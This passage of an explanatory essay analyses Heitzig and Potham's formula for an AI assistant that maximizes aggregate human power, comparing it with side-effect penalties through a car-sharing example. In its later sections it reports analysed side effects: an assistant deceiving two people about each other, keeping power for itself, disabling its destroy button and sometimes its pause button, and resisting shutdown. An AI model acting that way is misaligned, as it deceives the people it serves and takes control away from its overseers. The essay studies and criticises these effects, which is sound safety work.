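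The last row uses averages, but Heitzig and Potham calculate $P$ at each moment and then combine the moments. Only one person has the car on any given day, so each day scores 0.68 or 0.83. If neither Ana nor Ben could postpone a trip, alternating would score worse than giving Ben the car every day.

But individual power also includes goals that a person can reach later, at a discount. Suppose waiting a day multiplies a capability by 0.9, which the formula for individual power squares to 0.81. On Ben's days, Ana then has $\log_2(2 + 6 \times 0.81) = 2.78$ bits, and alternating scores about 2.3 every day. The formula therefore favours sharing the car when trips can wait.

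### Why this formula

The first few axioms are common in welfare economics. $P$ depends only on how much power each person has, not on who has which amount. It rises whenever anyone's power rises. If someone's power is the same under two arrangements, that person's level does not affect which arrangement ranks higher. These axioms imply that $P$ ranks arrangements by a sum of contributions, $\sum_h f(I_h)$, with the same function $f$ for everyone.

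Another axiom, delay invariance, requires the ranking to stay the same if all goals become harder to attain by the same factor. Because power is a logarithm, such a change subtracts the same number of bits from everybody. The product of people's bits fails this test, which is why adding a lamp to each room changed Ana's share of the car under that rule. Apart from constants, only three kinds of contribution pass:

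$$f(I) = 2^{\xi I}, \qquad f(I) = I, \qquad f(I) = -2^{-\xi I}$$

The first total favours people who already have a lot of power, and the second is the plain sum. Two further axioms each rule out both totals. Inequality aversion requires $P$ to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order, but such a transfer lowers the first total and leaves the plain sum unchanged. Limited trade-off requires that, between two equally powerful people, some loss to one is too large for any gain to the other to offset. Both totals violate this because a large enough gain can offset any loss.

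A third axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, has the same effect. It requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group leave $P$ unchanged. A person's contribution to $P$ must then shrink to zero as their power grows, which happens only in the third form. Together with the earlier axioms, this one therefore implies inequality aversion and limited trade-off.

If an all-powerful newcomer leaves $P$ unchanged, any less powerful newcomer lowers it. When Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, $P$ is 2. If Cleo moves in with 3 bits of her own and takes nothing from them, $P$ falls to 1.42. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics "in very large contexts", but this one arises with only three people. Their model takes the set of people as given, but an assistant that could influence who belonged to that set would have a reason to keep people out.

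The last axiom requires one person's power over two unrelated matters to add up, which puts the logarithm in front of the sum.

### The last bit

Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$. The sum inside the logarithm is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so $P = 0$. Now suppose Ana loses her bit and Ben's power rises to $x$ bits. Her term becomes $2^0 = 1$ and his becomes $2^{-x}$, so

$$P = -\log_2\left(1 + 2^{-x}\right) < 0$$

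However large $x$ is, $2^{-x}$ is above zero, so $P$ is lower than before. No gain to Ben can make up for the loss of Ana's last bit. Other people don't affect the comparison if their power stays the same, because they add the same amount to both sums.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version. If $k$ other people start with 1 bit each, no gains to all of them can make up for Ana's loss as long as

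$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

The sum is at most 1 before the change, since $(k+1)2^{-\xi} \le 1$, and above 1 afterwards.

With $\xi = 1$, the formula protects Ana against only one other person. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each start with 1 bit, the sum over all three is 1.5. After Ana loses her bit, the sum is $1 + 2 \times 2^{-x}$, which is below 1.5 if Ben and Cleo each end up with more than 2 bits. The formula rules out taking Ana's last choice to raise Ben from 2 options to a billion, but permits it to raise Ben and Cleo from 2 options to 5 each. To protect her against a million people, $\xi$ would have to be about 20, which comes close to counting only the worst-off person.

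People with more power have much weaker protection. With $\xi = 1$, if someone with 100 options loses one, the loss is offset if another person with 100 gains two, or if a person with 200 gains five.

### Dividing a resource

Suppose an assistant has $M$ units of some resource to divide between two people, and $m$ units give either of them $f(m)$ bits of power. Heitzig and Potham show that an equal split is best if power grows in proportion to the resource or more slowly. It can also be best when power grows somewhat faster. This depends on whether $2^{-\xi f(m)}$ is convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly as $m$ increases. If it is, starting from an equal split and moving a unit from one person to the other raises the first person's term by more than it lowers the second's.

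In one example from the 2025 paper, the world has many yes-or-no features. The agent in charge of each feature tosses a coin unless somebody pays one unit to decide. Power grows irregularly with money in this model, but an equal split of the money is still best when the total is even.

The result changes if power grows steeply enough. Heitzig and Potham give the example $f(m) = m^2$ with one unit to divide and $\xi = 1$, where the best choice is to give everything to one person. Doubling the total reverses this:

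| Total resource | Division | Power (bits) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Half each | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 unit | All to one person | 1 and 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 units | One each | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 units | All to one person | 4 and 0 | −0.09 |

With one unit, an equal split leaves both people with very little power, so neither has a whole bit for the formula to protect. With two units, each person can have one. Giving the whole resource to one person therefore scores highest when the resource is both scarce and more useful in large amounts. In that situation, the person left out may have nothing else to rely on.

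A small change to $f$ can prevent complete exclusion. If $f(m) = m^2 + 0.1\log m$, a person with no resources has infinitely negative power, and the best division gives one person about 14% of the resources.

### What else the assistant might do

Heitzig and Potham list several side effects of maximizing human power in this way. The assistant may redistribute power, which follows directly from inequality aversion. Other side effects concern what the assistant tells people and how much power it gains itself.

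A 2025 paper analyzes a case where an assistant misleads two people about each other. Each person has one goal and decides whether to cooperate.

| Choices | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If both people correctly predict each other's choice, exactly one of them cooperates. But if the assistant leads each to believe that the other will refuse, each prefers a chance of 1/3 to one of 1/6, so both cooperate. With $\xi = 1$ and the recommended exponent of 2 for individual power, $P$ is −1.83 when the assistant deceives them and −3.32 when it does not. (The values are negative because each person has only one goal and may fail to attain it.)

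Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for gaps between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts. They also say it is unclear whether such side effects are undesirable, since these occur only when they raise human power. That defence holds only if the measure of power counts everything people lose. Here, each person can no longer base decisions on what the other will really do, and neither person's measured capability includes that loss.

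The assistant may also gain more power than it gives away. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and only it can read most of the switches. It gives people the ones they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay the next box. The formula adds up only human power, so it doesn't limit the assistant's share.

Being able to pause or destroy the assistant is also a form of control. Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant usually leaves a pause button working but disables a destroy button, because its destruction would end its help for good. It may also disable the pause button if it expects the person to press it often. Their analysis includes only one person. If several people relied on the assistant, anyone who switched it off would also reduce the others' power, so the assistant would have another reason to resist.

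### Helping only where nobody loses

When Ana and Ben start alternating after Ben has had the car every day, Ben goes from 4 bits to an average of 2.5. The formula protects whoever has least, and in this case somebody else is the loser. To protect Ben, we could let the assistant work for Ana on condition that nobody falls below a baseline $b_h$:

$$\text{maximize } I_{\text{Ana}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad I_h \ge b_h \text{ for every person } h$$

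Heitzig and Potham mention a related option, in which an assistant serves one person but may not take actions it expects to lower aggregate human power in the long run. That condition protects only the total, so Ben could still lose power if others gained enough.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count losses person by person. They train an agent whose reward includes the prospects of others who will use the same environment after it. They measure prospects by expected reward, not by bits. One version of the extra reward is

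$$\sum_V p(V)\,\min\{V(s'),\, V(s_0)\}$$

Here $V$ is a possible measure of somebody's prospects, $p(V)$ is its probability, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the state the agent leaves behind. The minimum means the agent loses reward for making someone worse off than at the start, but gains none for making them better off.

They illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with. Each enters the grid at a different point and loses a point for every step. An agent that maximizes the others' average prospects leaves the doll near most of them. One that considers only the worst-off agent leaves it where the agent farthest from it has the shortest possible walk. An agent with the no-loss reward puts the doll back where it found it, because any other place would be worse for at least one of the others.

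In another experiment, two agents need the same key to make a box. The first agent learns from a reward that includes the second agent's reward, weighted by $\alpha$.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
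| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's loss is enough to make the first return it. Going first is zero-sum, so a larger weight only changes which agent waits. A no-loss condition is therefore most useful for preventing careless harm, such as an agent walking off with a key it no longer needs.

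A better-known method for limiting side effects, attainable utility preservation, takes the agent's own point of view. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give an agent a set $\mathcal{R}$ of extra reward functions that it does not pursue, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\right|$$

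$V_r$ is the most reward of type $r$ that the agent could obtain, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the agent acts cautiously even if the extra reward functions are random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by adjusting the strength of such a penalty during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

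But an agent's own abilities are a poor guide to Ben's. Suppose an assistant moves the car key from Ben's hook to Ana's. Ben can no longer use the car, but the penalty may be close to zero because the assistant can fetch the key just as easily from either hook.

### The baseline decides

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds, the first of which is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt under two of the three penalties, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it, which is irreversible. An assistant that had to keep Ben at his starting level of control would likewise have a reason to stop him from selling his car.

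The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In this test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both problems, although Krakovna and colleagues had to simulate what would follow so that delayed harm would count. It fails when doing nothing is itself harmful. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the comparison doesn't count any harm smaller than a crash.

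Now suppose Ana's assistant has repaired the household's only car, which would otherwise have stayed broken, and Ben has been driving it since. Four baselines lead to four different answers:

| Baseline | Ana's minimum (bits) | Ben's minimum (bits) | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each has now | 1 | 4 | Leave the car with Ben |
| What each would have had without the assistant | 1 | 1 | Give Ana the car every day |
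| What each would have if they took turns | 2 | 2.5 | Only have them alternate |
| 3 bits each | 3 | 3 | Nothing meets the condition |

The first baseline favours whoever already has the car, however they got it. The second lets the assistant undo everything it has done for Ben, much as the agent put the vase back on the belt. The third requires deciding beforehand that equal turns are fair. The choice of baseline, not the no-loss condition, therefore settles how Ana and Ben should share the car. Similarly, whether Yang and colleagues' bystanders counted as disempowered depended on the choice of reference assistant.

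Measuring the baseline in bits creates another problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and keep the same empowerment, so a penalty for lost empowerment could miss the change. Similarly, an assistant could take Ben's car and still meet the condition by giving him a lamp with enough colours.

### When every gain is somebody's loss

Suppose control is zero-sum, so Ana's and Ben's bits always add up to $c$, and the baseline is what they have now. Then

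$$I_A + I_B = c = b_A + b_B, \qquad I_A \ge b_A, \qquad I_B \ge b_B$$

The only solution is $I_A = b_A$ and $I_B = b_B$, so the assistant may not move any bits between the two people. It can help Ana only by increasing the total or by using capacity that nobody uses yet.

Even where control is only slightly rivalrous, a strict condition can rule out ordinary behaviour. An assistant that stands on one of the 8 tiles a bystander could reach reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.19 bits. An assistant bound by the condition could not help Ben lend Ana his car, because he has less control while she has it. People would need a way to waive their protection, and the assistant would have to ask whether they wanted to.

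Designers could allow small losses, but these can accumulate. If each action may reduce Ben's empowerment by up to 0.1 bits compared with doing nothing at that moment, ten actions can reduce it by one bit. Measuring losses against a fixed baseline prevents this but keeps the problems of the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues consider strict constraints too inflexible as a general rule. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs to make an omelette, even when someone wants one. They instead use a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. But if the penalty is a fixed $\beta$ for each bit of empowerment Ben loses, the assistant takes a bit from him whenever Ana gains more than $\beta$ times what he loses. If Ana gains one bit for each bit Ben loses, the assistant takes everything when $\beta$ is below 1 and nothing when $\beta$ is above 1.

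Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this because the relative weight it gives to each person's power depends on how much each has. A small change in Ben's power counts $2^{\xi(I_A - I_B)}$ times as much as an equal change in Ana's. With $\xi = 1$, if she has 3 bits and he has 1, the change in his power counts four times as much. If both have the same amount, the weights are equal, and moving power from either person to the other lowers $P$.

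### Objections to equalizing control

Protecting Ana may require Ben to give up the car even though he can do more with it. Suppose there are 6 units of a resource, each of which gives Ana 1 bit or Ben 2. Giving Ben everything produces 12 bits, but Ana gets none. With $\xi = 1$, the formula gives Ana 3.67 units, worth 3.67 bits, and Ben 2.33 units, worth 4.67 bits. Ben receives less of the resource despite being the better user, and the total falls by almost a third.

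A defender can reply that Ben still ends up with more power than Ana, and that the 12 bits would be no use to her. If Ben used the resource to help her, for instance by driving her places, her power would already reflect that. Heitzig and Potham connect their strong aversion to inequality with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights, but accept that it may seem extreme.

This reply is most convincing for a person's last bit of empowerment. It is less convincing when both people already have many options. A sum of bits already favours the person with fewer options, and a critic can reasonably ask why the formula should favour that person again. If Ana has 16 options and Ben has 128, the formula counts doubling Ana's options eight times as much as doubling Ben's.

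Another objection is that the formula treats everybody alike, so it cannot give less weight to the power of someone who uses it to dominate others. It does, however, include the effect on the victim's power. Suppose Ben has 3 bits and keeps Ana locked up with none, and taking his key would leave him with 2. With $\xi = 1$, taking the key raises $P$ as long as Ana gains more than about 0.2 bits.

The objective protects Ana less reliably if locking her up is the only choice Ben has. He then has 1 bit and she has none. If the assistant takes his key, he has none and she has $x$ bits, and the sum inside the logarithm changes from 1.5 to $1 + 2^{-x}$. $P$ rises only if $x$ is more than 1. If Ana would have just one yes-or-no choice after her release, $P$ is the same whether the assistant frees her or leaves Ben the key.

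Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, but they say they did not study people's power over each other's power. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method lets designers weight people separately, so they could give less weight to someone who dominates others. Somebody would then have to decide who deserves less protection, and someone could use the same weights to harm people on purpose.

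The evidence is also very limited. The 2025 paper reports only one experiment, with one robot and one person in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way. With only one person, nobody could lose power to someone else, so the experiment could not test how the formula divides power between people. The 2026 revision analyses simple examples and calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail, as well as tests with real people in large environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

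Mistakes about the least powerful people would matter most. With $\xi = 1$, overestimating someone's power by 1 bit changes their term by 0.25 if they really have 1 bit, but by less than 0.01 if they have 6 bits. An assistant that wrongly believed a person could manage without the car would be much too willing to take it away.

People would also have a reason to mislead the assistant. This formula can reward them for understating what they can do without the car, whereas a sum of bits rewards Ana for exaggerating what she could do with it. If Ben claims that he cannot walk anywhere, and so has 0 bits without the car instead of 1, maximizing $P$ over average bits raises his share of the days from 52% to 67%.
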